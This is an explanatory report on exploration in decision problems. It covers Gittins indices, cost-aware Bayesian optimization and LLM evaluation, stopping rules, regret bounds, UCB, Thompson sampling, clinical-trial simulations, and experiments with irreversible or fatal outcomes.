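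### Tuning and testing AI systems

Someone who tunes a machine-learning system pays for every run but uses only the best settings, which is close to Weitzman's problem. A popular rule picks the run with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far, divided by the run's cost. In the example with 10 in hand, this rule picks project 1, which is the wrong choice when there is no delay. The rule also ignores how expensive research is overall, so if all runs cost the same, it chooses the same ones whether each costs 0.0001 or 1,000,000.

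*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) instead used the reservation price, in the method for related settings described earlier. The paper tested two versions on random functions, standard test functions and three simulated engineering problems, generally with 16 repetitions and a fixed budget. On random functions of 16 variables, both versions clearly beat methods that plan several runs ahead, but the simpler improvement rules usually did about as well as the two versions. With 32 variables and equal costs, no method did better than picking points at random.

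The main version of the index matched or beat its rivals on a pest-control problem and on landing a simulated spacecraft, but did poorly at pushing objects with a robot. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues suspect that the robot problem had fewer separate peaks than their prior implied. They expected the index to do best with many variables, because most settings are then far apart and the result at one is little help in predicting the result at another, as the theory assumes.

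The reservation price can also determine when to stop. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses it in a stopping rule, but the rule's guarantee is weak when settings are related. According to Vu and colleagues, the result is then no worse on average than stopping after a single run.

Generating several answers with a language model and keeping the best is simpler, because every new answer comes from the same distribution and the only decision is when to stop. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each answer cost 0.005, the reservation price would be 0.9. The agent should then stop at the first answer scoring at least 0.9, which would take ten answers on average. In practice nobody knows the distribution in advance, so the method in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) learns it from the answers.

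*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) uses staged projects to decide which language-model tests to run. A developer may have hundreds of combinations of model, prompt and settings, and running every one on every test question is expensive. The paper's program, GittinsEval, treats each combination as a project and each batch of questions as a stage. It runs the next batch on the combination with the highest index. The theory requires the developer to finish testing a combination before choosing it, which few would want to do. GittinsEval therefore uses a separate rule to recommend one. It picks the combination with the highest estimated score after subtracting one standard deviation for uncertainty.

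The researchers tested GittinsEval on stored answers, so they could compare each recommendation with the true best combination. Three of the test sets had 103 to 152 combinations and 805 to 1,000 questions each. The others were 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 1,500 combinations per subject. GittinsEval often found a combination almost as good as the best for 1 to 2% of the cost of testing everything, and its stopping rule typically ended the search at 1 to 10% of the full cost.

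These savings may be somewhat overstated. The more successful of the two versions took its prior from average scores in the same data, and Xie, He and Cao also used the same test sets to choose the batch sizes and the weight on cost. A developer with a new test would have to get this information elsewhere. The program also treats the combinations as independent, although 1,500 combinations of 15 models and 100 prompt templates must have a lot in common. That may be why Bayesian optimization, which can use results from one combination to predict another, sometimes did better on MMLU subjects with few questions.

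## How exploration grows with patience, and when it stops

In the examples so far, a higher γ has made the untried option more attractive. For example, the new drug's index rises from 0.559 at γ = 0.5 to 0.870 at γ = 0.99. If the agent can drop an option at any time, that option's index never falls as γ rises. But however close γ is to 1, the agent may still give up on an option that is better than the one it keeps and never find out.

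### Why more patience never lowers the index

If the known option pays exactly the uncertain option's index at some γ, the best stopping rule has the same expected value as taking the known option throughout.

The losses come first, because at any later round the agent continues only if it expects to do at least as well from then on as with the known option. Its expected total gain over the known option from any later round onwards is therefore never negative.

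If γ rises to γ′ and the stopping rule stays the same, the weight of round t grows by the factor (γ′/γ)^t. Multiplying everything from the second round onwards by γ′/γ, then everything from the third round onwards by γ′/γ again, and so on, gives the same result. Each step enlarges a total that is zero or positive, so the overall total cannot fall below zero. The agent therefore at least breaks even against the same known option at γ′, so the index at γ′ is at least as high as at γ.

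The doctor's simple plan breaks even at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0.8, it still loses 0.1 cures on the first patient but gains 0.133 on later ones.

The index can also stay the same as γ rises. An option that pays 30 now and can never pay more has an index of 30 at every γ. The argument depends on the agent being free to stop. If an option paid well at first and then committed the agent to losses, a more patient agent would value it less.

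More patience can only strengthen the case for exploring an uncertain option over a known one. If both options are uncertain, more patience can raise both indices and may change which one is higher.

### How fast the premium grows

Daniel Russo proved in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* that when the agent's belief about an option's average payoff follows a normal distribution, the index approaches the γ-quantile of that belief as the agent becomes more patient and γ approaches 1. The γ-quantile is the value that the true average falls below with probability γ. At γ = 0.99, for example, the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the true average is higher than this value. The index of a very patient agent is therefore an upper confidence bound, a high but still plausible estimate of the average payoff.

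The proof traps the index between two simpler problems. For the upper limit, Russo gives the agent more information than it could really have, by assuming that a single trial reveals the true average. If x is the learning premium in standard deviations of the belief, the agent breaks even when

x = γ/(1−γ) × E[max(Z − x, 0)],

where Z is a standard normal variable. The left side is what the agent gives up in the first round, and the right side is what it gains later if the option turns out to be good enough to keep. The weight γ/(1−γ) grows with the effective horizon, while the chance of an average far above the estimate falls roughly as exp(−x²/2). As a result, x can grow only about as fast as √(2 ln(1/(1−γ))).

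The proof of the lower limit uses a crude plan in which the agent tries the option for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the results, then keeps it or drops it for good. If single results vary as much as the agent's belief does, the trial lasts 22 rounds at γ = 0.99, which is 22% of the effective horizon, and 85 rounds at γ = 0.9999, which is under 1%. A very patient agent loses almost nothing by learning, so even this plan gives a lower limit that grows at the same rate as the upper limit.

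The quantile is a poor estimate of the index at ordinary values of γ, however. Solving the equation for the upper limit gives these premiums, in standard deviations of the belief:

| γ | Effective horizon | Premium implied by the quantile | Highest possible premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.33 | 1.72 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3.09 | 2.44 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 3.72 | 3.06 |

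The theorem guarantees that the gap between the last two columns eventually closes, but it closes extremely slowly. The gap would still be 0.57 with an effective horizon of ten billion rounds. The quantile does capture the pattern, in which the premium grows without limit but only roughly triples when the horizon becomes a thousand times longer.

The true premium is lower still when results are noisy. Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, proved that extra noise never raises the index if the agent's belief stays the same. An agent with clean results could always add random noise to them itself, so it can do at least as well as one whose results were noisy to begin with. Yao's bounds also imply that

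premium in standard deviations of the belief < (standard deviation of the belief / standard deviation of one result) / √(2 ln(1/γ)).

Suppose a doctor is uncertain by about 1 point how much a drug lowers blood pressure on average, and individual patients vary by 10 points. At γ = 0.9, the premium is below 0.22 points, while the quantile gives 1.28. At γ = 0.99, the premium is below 0.71, while the quantile gives 2.33. The doctor's belief already contains as much evidence as 100 patients would provide, so the 10-patient horizon at γ = 0.9 is too short to change it much. A doctor who used the quantile as the index would waste patients on an experiment with little chance of success. Russo says the main limit of the result is that the quantile does not account for how long learning takes.

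Fu Chang and Tze Leung Lai had already found the connection in 1987 by treating the results as a continuous stream. According to Russo, few bandit researchers know of their analysis because it was so complex.

Kelly proved in 1981 that, for options that either succeed or fail, the best policy approaches a simple rule as the agent becomes more patient. The agent chooses the option with the fewest failures and, in a tie, the one with the most successes. Under this rule, an untried drug ranks above one with a thousand cures and one failure. The failure proves that the second drug is not perfect, while the untried drug might be, and an agent with an almost endless future has time to find out. At γ = 0.99, the best policy still differs considerably from this rule. In Villar and colleagues' table, the untried drug (index 0.870) ranks above a drug with three cures and one failure (0.853) but just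 below one with four cures and one failure (0.872).

### Settling on the worse option

Suppose the new drug actually cures 80% of patients and the standard drug 60%. At γ = 0.9, the doctor drops the new drug if the first patient fails to recover, which has a 20% chance. Other unlucky starts, such as a cure followed by two failures, bring the total chance of dropping it to roughly a quarter. At γ = 0.99, the doctor drops it only after at least two failures, and the total chance of dropping it falls to about 6%.

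At any γ below 1, there is some chance that the doctor gives up on a better drug and returns to the standard one for good. Enough failures in a row would push any new drug's index below the standard drug's 0.6, and a drug that doesn't cure everybody can always fail that many times.

This is incomplete learning. When the alternative is a known option, the only lasting mistake is to drop a new option that is better. If the doctor kept using a new drug that was worse than the standard one, the results would eventually show this and the doctor would stop. But a doctor who drops a better drug gets no more results that could reveal the mistake.

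Michael Rothschild started the economic study of this problem in 1974 with a seller who can choose among a few prices and doesn't know how customers will respond to them. He showed that even a seller who experiments optimally may never learn which price is best. Brezzi and Lai extended the finding to a general class of problems that the Gittins index solves, and traced the incomplete learning to discounting, in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (2000).

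Unlike with drugs, a seller can learn about one price by charging another, but the problem remains. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example with two possible demand curves. At price p, the chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, the chance of a sale is 50% on both curves, so neither a sale nor a refusal helps the seller tell which curve is correct.

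A seller who thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first, and who maximizes expected profit from the next customer, charges exactly 1. Neither the belief nor the price changes after any customer, so the seller loses 6 to 8% of the attainable profit forever.

That seller is greedy, but even a seller who values information may not escape. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that for some pairs of demand curves, the optimal policy of a seller who discounts can also lead to the uninformative price. Harrison and colleagues point out that McLennan's result depends on discounting. They also modified the greedy policy to avoid uninformative prices, which keeps the expected total loss below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

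The agent stops exploring when another trial is worth less to it than the reward it would give up, so stopping is not a mistake. For a patient agent, the average loss from stopping is also small. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, consider someone who repeatedly chooses a set of tools without knowing how useful each one is. They could follow a plan like Robbins's, trying the whole set in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and otherwise using what currently looks best. The best policy must do at least as well, so as γ approaches 1, its average value per round approaches what someone who knew from the start how useful each tool is would get.

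### Waiting for a breakthrough

In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) built a model with a short formula for how long an agent should keep going when nothing has worked yet. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) derive the formula for a single agent in an earlier working paper with the same title.

The known option pays λ a year. The uncertain project is either good or bad. A bad project never pays anything, while a good one produces breakthroughs at random moments, b times a year on average, which are together worth g a year on average. Good and bad projects look the same until the first breakthrough, which proves that the project is good, and the agent then stays with it forever.

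Every year without a breakthrough makes the agent more pessimistic. If it starts with a probability of 1/2 that the project is good, the probability after t years without success is

p = e^(−bt) / (1 + e^(−bt)).

With b = 0.2, or one breakthrough every five years, the probability falls to 27% after five years.

The agent should quit when continuing a little longer costs as much as it can be expected to bring in. Per year, it gives up λ − gp in current payoff. Breakthroughs arrive at an expected rate of bp, and the first one raises its income from λ to g for good, which is worth (g − λ)/r at a discount rate of r. The cut-off is therefore the p that solves

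λ − gp = bp(g − λ)/r.

Suppose a good project is worth twice as much as the known option, so λ = 1 and g = 2. At a discount rate of 5%, the equation becomes 1 − 2p = 4p, and the agent quits when p reaches 1/6. An agent that considered only current payoffs would quit as soon as p fell below 1/2, which here happens immediately.

| Discount rate | Probability at which the agent quits | Years without success | Good projects abandoned | Gain over the known option |
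|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 1.7 | 71% | 6% |
| 5% | 17% | 8.0 | 20% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 18.6 | 2% | 44% |

The last column compares the expected discounted value of the whole plan with that of the known option alone. An agent that knew from the start whether the project was good would gain 50%. At a discount rate of 0.5%, an agent that has to find out by trying the project gets most of that gain, even though it spends over 18 years on every bad project. At a discount rate of 50%, it gets about an eighth of the gain.

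The agent's waiting time grows more slowly than its patience. Dividing the discount rate by 100 makes the agent wait only 11 times as long. Each year without success cuts the odds that the project is good by 18%, so the odds shrink exponentially and reach even a very low cut-off fairly soon.

The share of good projects that the agent abandons is r/(r + b), so it depends only on how the discount rate compares with the rate of breakthroughs. If a good project produced two breakthroughs a year instead of one every five years, and g stayed the same, an agent with a discount rate of 50% would abandon only 20% of good projects, each after less than ten months. Fast feedback can therefore make up for impatience, and a patient organization working on a problem where success takes decades may be no more thorough than an impatient one that gets results within months.

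Agents also explore less when the known option is better. If it paid 1.5 instead of 1, an agent with a discount rate of 5% would quit after 2.6 years and abandon 60% of good projects. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) found a similar effect with two competitors. In one type of equilibrium, the competitor whose known option is better experiments less. They suggest this is one reason new technology often comes from startups rather than market leaders.

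Keller and colleagues mainly studied groups whose members can all see one another's results. If ten laboratories act as one, a breakthrough in any of them benefits all ten, so the right side of the equation is ten times larger. At a discount rate of 50%, they would quit at a probability of 17%, just like a single laboratory with a rate of 5%. But if each laboratory cares only about its own income, each would prefer the others to do the experimenting. In the equilibrium where all of them behave alike, they stop at 42%, the same as a laboratory on its own, so adding laboratories doesn't prevent any good projects from being abandoned.

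### What early stopping does to a clinical trial

Clinical trials are the standard example of a bandit problem, and Villar and colleagues simulated trials that used the Gittins index to assign patients to treatments. In the main simulation, 148 patients received either a control treatment that cured 30% of patients or a new one that cured 50%. The researchers repeated the simulation 10,000 times with each rule for assigning patients. The table also shows each rule's statistical power, which is the chance that a trial finds a statistically significant advantage for the better treatment.

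| Rule | Patients on the better treatment | Average cures | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson's rule (modified) | 69% | 64.9 | 80% |
| Greedy | 78% | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |

If every patient had received the better treatment, there would have been 74 cures. The index rule comes within four of that total and produces 11 more cures than equal randomization.

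The rule stopped using the better treatment in only 0.35% of the simulated trials, compared with 17% for the greedy rule. Its power is low because it moves away from the control treatment so quickly that only 19 patients on average receive the control. That is enough for the rule to act on, but usually too few for a statistically significant result.

The control's measured cure rate was also too low, averaging 23% when the true rate was 30%. The rule drops a treatment after a run of bad luck, and the treatment's average then can't recover. The new treatment, which the rule kept using, had a measured rate of 49.6%, very close to its true rate. Options that an explorer has abandoned will therefore tend to look worse in its records than they were.

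Whether the 11 extra cures justify the loss of power depends on how many later patients the result affects. Suppose that doctors elsewhere adopt the new treatment only after a significant result, and that nobody runs a second trial. Equal randomization then makes adoption about 45 percentage points more likely, and adoption raises each later patient's chance of a cure by 20 points. With more than about 125 later patients, equal randomization would produce more cures overall. The index rule still maximizes the rewards it is given, but those rewards did not include cures outside the trial.

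For a rare disease there may be few such patients. Villar and colleagues simulated this case with 80 patients and four treatments that cured 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The index rule cured nearly 42 patients on average but had practically no power. Equal randomization cured only 36, and with a power of 30% it would probably still have failed to detect a difference between the treatments.

With more than two treatments, a compromise works well. The researchers gave every fourth patient the control treatment and used the Gittins index to choose among the three new treatments for the rest. In a trial with 423 patients, where one new treatment cured 50% and all the others 30%, this hybrid had a power of 92.5% and produced 182 cures. Equal randomization had a power of 81% and produced 148 cures, while the pure index rule had a power of 43% and produced 198.

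As of 2015, Villar and colleagues knew of no real trial that had used these rules. One obstacle is that the doctor has to know how each patient responded before treating the next, which is rarely possible when a treatment takes months to work.

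## Measuring exploration without a discount factor

Computing the Gittins index requires a discount factor and a prior, and an agent may have neither. A company testing two versions of a web page has no particular reason to value next month's visitors less than today's, and it may not know how well either version will do. A second line of research, which goes back to Robbins's coins, therefore measures how much an agent loses by having to learn.

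Regret over T rounds is the expected total reward from always choosing the best option, minus the agent's expected total reward. Suppose a doctor has two new drugs that cure 60% and 50% of patients, and knows neither rate. The regret, measured in cures, is 0.1 times the expected number of patients who get the second drug.

The Gittins index gives the best average result over the environments the agent thinks possible, weighted by the prior, but it may do badly in some of them. Researchers who study regret instead look for a guarantee that holds in every environment of some class, such as every pair of cure rates, including pairs the agent would have thought unlikely.

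No fixed discount factor gives such a guarantee. In the earlier example, where a new drug cures 80% of patients and the standard one cures 60%, a doctor with γ = 0.9 has roughly a one-in-four chance of dropping the better drug for good. Doing so loses 0.2 cures per patient on average, so expected regret grows by about 0.05 per patient and reaches about 500 after 10,000 patients. Gutin and Farias (2016) prove in *Optimistic Gittins Indices* that for every γ below 1 there is some environment in which regret keeps growing in proportion to T.

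### The least an agent has to explore

In 1985 Lai and Robbins partly answered the question that Robbins had left open, by proving how much exploration is unavoidable in the long run. They had to exclude rules like "always use the first drug", which has no regret at all when the first drug happens to be better. So they considered only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every environment. Under any such rule, for large T, the agent must try an inferior option at least about

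ln T / d(p, p*)

times on average. Here p is the inferior option's success rate, p* is the best option's, and d is an information distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how fast results from the inferior option show that its rate is not p*:

d(p, p*) = p ln(p/p*) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−p*)).

For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, d is 0.0204.

| Rounds | Trials of the inferior drug | Share of all rounds | Regret |
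|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 450 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 680 | 0.07% | 68 |
| 100,000,000 | 900 | 0.0009% | 90 |

The total never stops growing, but each tenfold increase in T adds only about 113 trials, so the share shrinks towards zero.

The logarithm comes from limiting the chance of wrongly giving up on the better drug. Suppose the drug that seems to cure 50% of patients really cures slightly more than 60%. The chance that n patients would make it look as bad as 50% is roughly exp(−0.0204n). An agent that gave up on the drug as a result would lose something in almost every remaining round, so its regret would be proportional to T. To keep the expected loss small, it can accept only about a 1/T chance of this mistake, and setting exp(−0.0204n) = 1/T gives n = ln T/0.0204.

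The bound is asymptotic, so the numbers in the table are not exact minimums for those values of T. For rates of 0.6 and 0.59, the formula gives 44,000 trials of the worse drug in 10,000 rounds, which is impossible. This means 10,000 rounds are too few to tell the two drugs apart reliably. But the choice matters little, because even a doctor who always used the worse drug would lose only 100 cures.

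### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

The usual rule based on upper confidence bounds, or UCB rule, works as follows for payoffs between 0 and 1:

1. Try every option once.
2. In each later round t, compute for every option its average payoff so far plus √(α ln t / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried it and α is a constant that controls how much the agent explores.
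3. Choose the option with the highest total, record the result and go on to the next round.

Suppose α = 2 and, after 1,000 rounds, one drug has cured 60% of 800 patients and the other 50% of 200. Their totals are 0.60 + 0.13 = 0.73 and 0.50 + 0.26 = 0.76, so the next patient gets the drug with the lower cure rate. If the averages stayed the same, that drug would have the higher total until about 260 patients in all had received it.

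An option's bonus shrinks when the agent uses it and slowly grows when the agent doesn't, because ln t keeps rising. Every option therefore gets another chance sooner or later, which prevents incomplete learning. (It is a sensible policy only where a bad trial does no permanent damage.)

The regret of this rule grows with ln T in every environment, but the constant in the proven bound is large. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) uses an upper limit of about 4α ln T/Δ² on the trials of an inferior option, where Δ is the gap between its average payoff and the best one. With α = 2 and a gap of 0.1, this allows 7,370 trials in 10,000 rounds and 11,050 in a million, about 16 times the Lai-Robbins figures. A variant called KL-UCB uses the information distance to set the bonus, and its regret matches the Lai-Robbins bound in the long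 run, including the constant.

A small gap makes the inferior option harder to detect but reduces the regret from each use of it. The worst environments have intermediate gaps, around √(K/T) for K options. No rule can keep its regret below a constant times √(KT) in all of them, and the UCB rule's worst-case regret is within a factor of about √(ln T) of that bound.

To follow Thompson's 1933 rule, the agent doesn't need to calculate each option's chance of being the best, because random draws produce the right probabilities automatically. In each round of Thompson sampling, the agent

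1. draws one value at random from its posterior for each option;
2. chooses the option with the highest draw;
3. updates that option's posterior with the result.

If the standard drug cures 60% of patients, the first patient gets an untried drug with probability 0.4. If the new drug fails, the probability drops to 0.16 for the next patient, and to 0.064 after a second failure. A doctor using the Gittins index at γ = 0.9 would drop the new drug after the first failure and never return to it.

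Thompson sampling uses a prior, but its guarantee doesn't depend on the prior being right. With flat priors on options that succeed or fail, its regret matches the Lai-Robbins bound in every environment. Researchers proved this only around 2012. According to Gutin and Farias, researchers had mostly ignored the rule until about then, when an experimental study by Chapelle and Li showed how well it worked.

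### A horizon in place of γ

In a problem with T rounds, T serves as the effective horizon, which is 1/(1−γ) under discounting. The agent can therefore either compute the index for the number of rounds it has left, or keep discounting and raise γ as time passes.

Lattimore took the first route, for normally distributed payoffs. The premium in that index is roughly s√(2 ln β), where s is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the option and β grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds left. In a problem of 20,000 rounds, Lattimore's approximation gives the following premiums for an option that the agent has tried 100 times, if single results have a standard deviation of 1:

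| Rounds left | Premium in the index | Bonus under the UCB rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | about 0 | 0.44 |

The index's bonus for uncertain options disappears when too little time is left to benefit from exploring them, while the UCB bonus keeps growing to the end. Lattimore considers this one reason why rules that use the horizon do better in practice. It also made the regret guarantee harder to prove, because the best option can look bad late on, when its bonus is too small to make the agent try it again. The proof shows that the agent has usually learned enough in the first half for this to do little harm.

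The guarantee for a fixed number of rounds assumes a flat prior. With other normal priors, regret still eventually grows with ln T, but a badly chosen prior can make it much larger for a long time. This is because an agent in a bandit problem collects its own data, and gets very little about an option that its prior rates too low. Someone predicting the weather gets the same data whatever they believed at the start, so the data soon correct a bad prior.

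The agent also has to know T. It could guess a horizon and restart with twice that horizon whenever time runs out, but in one set of experiments this did almost ten times worse than the plain UCB rule. Gutin and Farias instead set γ = 1 − 1/t in round t. The effective horizon is then t, so in round 500 the agent plans as if about 500 rounds remained.

They also replaced the index with Edwards's upper estimate, which assumes that one trial reveals the option's true average payoff and is much easier to compute. It solves

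λ = m + γ E[max(λ − X, 0)],

where m is the option's expected payoff and X is its true average, as uncertain as the agent currently is about it. The result is always at least as high as the real index, hence the "optimistic" in the paper's title.

For example, a doctor might have a standard drug that cures 60% of patients and an untried one with a flat prior. At first γ is so low that the doctor uses the standard drug. In round 3, the untried drug's optimistic index passes 0.6, so the doctor tries it. If it fails, its index falls below 0.6 but then rises again with γ, and the doctor tries it again in round 14. If it keeps failing, the next attempts come in rounds 56 and 197. A doctor who counts all patients equally and expects many more of them loses little by these later attempts and guards against abandoning a better drug, but they wouldn't be worthwhile for a doctor who discounted at γ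 = 0.9.

Gutin and Farias proved that the regret of this rule matches the Lai-Robbins bound for options that succeed or fail. In a longer paper with the same title, Farias and Gutin (2022) extended the proof to indices that look any fixed number of trials ahead. They left open whether the result also holds for the exact Gittins index with a rising γ.

They compared the rule with Thompson sampling and two others. Bayes UCB uses as its index the γ-quantile of the agent's belief, with γ = 1 − 1/t. Information-directed sampling weighs the regret a choice is likely to cause against how much it would reveal about which option is best. The table shows average regret:

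| Rule | 10 success-or-failure options, 1,000 rounds | 10 options with normal payoffs, 1,000 rounds | 100 success-or-failure options, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic index, one trial ahead | 18.1 | 49.2 | 287 |
| Closer approximation to the Gittins index | 17.5 | 47.6 | not run |
| Information-directed sampling | 19.0 | 55.8 | not run |
| Bayes UCB | 22.7 | 60.3 | 381 |
| Thompson sampling | 27.4 | 67.4 | 348 |

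The standard errors in the first column are 0.6 to 0.7, so the top three results in that column are too close to rank. But the optimistic index took 0.2 seconds per run in that test, compared with 8 seconds for information-directed sampling and hours for the closer approximation.

Bayes UCB probably does worse because it explores too much, since the quantile is well above the true index at ordinary discount factors.

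The last column shows that the Lai-Robbins bound is little help in choosing between these rules in practice. All three match it in the long run, yet after a million rounds Thompson sampling still had 21% more regret than the optimistic index. Every rule in the table also had an advantage in these tests, because the researchers drew the options from the prior that the rules assumed.

### More options than the agent can try

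If one drug cures 60% of patients and 1,000 others each cure 50%, the Lai-Robbins formula gives about 450,000 trials of the inferior drugs for a problem of 10,000 rounds. That is far too few rounds to find the best drug, so searching for it isn't worthwhile.

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, study an extreme case in which each option pays a fixed amount, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one trial reveals that amount. With K options, the chance of having found the best one after t trials is at most t/K. But an agent that wants only to get within 0.05 of the maximum needs about 20 trials on average, however many options there are.

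Thompson sampling does badly here because, while most options are untried, some of them are almost certainly better than anything the agent has found. It therefore picks a new option in nearly every round and earns 0.5 on average. With an unlimited supply of options, its discounted regret is 1/(2(1−γ)), or 50 at γ = 0.99. A satisficing agent, which settles for the first option that is good enough, can keep its regret below 1/√(1−γ), or 10. At γ = 0.9999, Thompson sampling's regret is 5,000 and the satisficing agent's bound is 100.

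An agent that follows the Gittins index already satisfices in this case. An untried option's index is 1/(1 + √(1−γ)), which is 0.909 at γ = 0.99. The agent therefore keeps the first option whose reward exceeds 0.909, which takes 11 trials on average to find, and its discounted regret is 9.1. Without a discount factor, the problem does not determine when the agent should stop trying new options.

When results are noisy, the agent can't be sure whether an option is good enough. Russo and Van Roy's version of Thompson sampling handles this with a tolerance D. In each round, the agent draws a value from its posterior for every option it has tried. It then uses the earliest-tried option whose draw is within D of the highest possible payoff, or tries a new option if there is none. In simulations with 250 options and D = 0.05, regret per round fell much faster in the early rounds than under ordinary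 Thompson sampling, both with and without noise.

Someone still has to choose D, and it should be smaller when there are more rounds. For success-or-failure options with flat priors, Russo and Van Roy set D to 3/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so D is 0.03 for 10,000 rounds. In their simulations, regret grew in proportion to √T, the best possible rate for this problem, but their proof guarantees only a rate of T^(2/3).

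Unlike the Gittins rule, the method also works when options are related. In another simulation, an agent using the method had 50 rounds to choose among 400 advertisements, whose payoffs depended partly on two shared features and partly on the individual advertisement. It averaged 1.21 a round. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which learned about the features but never settled, averaged 0.67, and a version that settled but ignored the features averaged 0.79.

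### When only the final choice counts

Everything so far assumes that the agent cares what happens during the trials. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease, where each patient's outcome matters, with tests of a new face cream. The manufacturer measures how well several formulas moisturize skin and then sells one. A poor formula costs no more to test than a good one, and only the product sold matters. The same is true of a Go program that simulates possible moves before making one, because simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one.

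The measure for such cases is simple regret, the gap in average payoff between the best option and the one the agent finally recommends. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls it the least understood measure in this area, where most researchers instead study how often an agent identifies the best option. The two measures can differ a lot. An agent that recommends a formula with a success rate of 0.599 when the best has 0.6 fails to identify the best one, but its simple regret is only 0.001.

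Bubeck and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the slower a rule's ordinary regret grows during the trials, the more slowly its simple regret can shrink. The theorem covers three or more success-or-failure options with different success rates. It holds because a rule with low regret tries inferior options too rarely to compare them precisely. If regret grows with ln n over n trials, as it does under the UCB rule, simple regret can fall only like a power of n. If the agent divides its trials equally, regret grows in proportion to n, but simple regret falls exponentially.

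For example, a doctor might test two drugs on 10,000 patients, one that cures 60% of patients and one that cures 50%. Giving each drug to 5,000 patients loses 500 cures compared with giving everyone the better drug, and leaves practically no chance of recommending the wrong one. Giving the worse drug to only 450 patients loses 45 cures, and the chance of a wrong recommendation is about 1 in 60,000 if the split is fixed in advance. The equal split is better if the trial's own outcomes don't matter. If they count as much as later ones, the 455 extra lost cures are outweighed only if nearly 300 million later patients receive the recommended drug.

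An equal split is not the best plan for a modest budget, because it gives hopeless options as many trials as close contenders. Bubeck and colleagues found that the UCB rule can give better recommendations with such a budget, despite its worse long-run rate, if the agent recommends the option it has tried most often. A higher α helps here because the agent then tries seemingly inferior options more often.

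The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a rule designed for this purpose, called Successive Rejects. The agent tries all remaining options equally often, discards the one with the lowest average, and repeats this until one is left. The number of trials it needs depends mainly on H, the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior options, where Δ is the gap between an option's true average and the best option's. Suppose the best of ten options succeeds 60% of the time. If the other nine succeed 50% of the time, H is 900. If one of the nine succeeds 50% of the time and the other eight succeed 10% of the time, H is 132, so the agent needs about a seventh as many trials. Splitting trials equally among all ten options would save little in the second case, because 80% of the trials would go to options that a few results could have ruled out.

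## When an experiment cannot be undone

If the doctor's new drug fails, one patient goes uncured and the doctor can go back to the standard drug for the next. But a company that tries out a new process in its only factory could burn the factory down and lose the income from the old process as well.

### Pricing a test that may be fatal

Suppose the known option pays λ a round and the agent can test a new method. With probability p the method works and pays 1 in every round, starting with the test. With probability q the test is fatal, and the agent never receives another reward from anything. Otherwise the agent gets nothing in the test round and goes back to λ. The test is worth making if

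p + (1−p−q)γλ > λ.

With q = 0, this is the earlier example in which one trial settles the matter. As γ approaches 1, the reward given up during the test no longer counts for much, and the condition becomes

p(1−λ) > qλ.

The left side is the expected gain in each later round, and the right side is the expected loss. For p = 0.1, the highest risk the agent should accept is:

| γ | Known option pays 0.5 | Known option pays 0.9 |
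|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.011 | No test, even a safe one |
| 0.99 | 0.092 | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

As the agent becomes more patient, it is at first more willing to take risks because the test round matters less, but the limits in the last row hold however patient it is. Each additional future round is one in which a better method could help, but also one the agent could lose. If λ is 0.9 and q is 0.02, the agent loses an average of 8.8 by running the test at γ = 0.999 and 81 at γ = 0.9999.

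The condition can also be written as λ < p/(p+q). When a test is harmless, a very patient agent's index approaches 1 even if success is unlikely. With a 1% risk of death (q = 0.01), the index cannot rise above 0.91 for p = 0.1, or above 0.09 for p = 0.001. So the unlikely projects that a patient agent favors in ordinary research are the first to become unattractive when failure can be fatal.

An agent rarely knows q, and learning it by experience is dangerous. Suppose a procedure has the same unknown chance of being fatal each time, and the agent starts with a flat prior over that chance. After n harmless trials, the expected risk of the next one is 1/(n+2), so the agent needs 89 harmless trials to bring the risk below the 0.011 in the table. Under that prior, its chance of surviving 89 trials is only 1 in 90. Evidence about fatal risks therefore has to come mostly from other sources, such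 as simulations or other people's accidents.

### Traps

A trap is a state that the agent cannot leave, so a mistake that leads there is permanent. Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out traps by assuming the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption removes the failures that matter most. An algorithm that assumes normally distributed noise usually does only a little worse on real noise, but one that assumes every mistake is reversible can fail completely.

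With traps, no rule can guarantee low regret. Suppose an agent must choose between two identical doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. For any rule the agent follows, some arrangement of the doors makes it choose wrongly with probability at least 1/2, so its expected regret after T rounds is at least about T/2.

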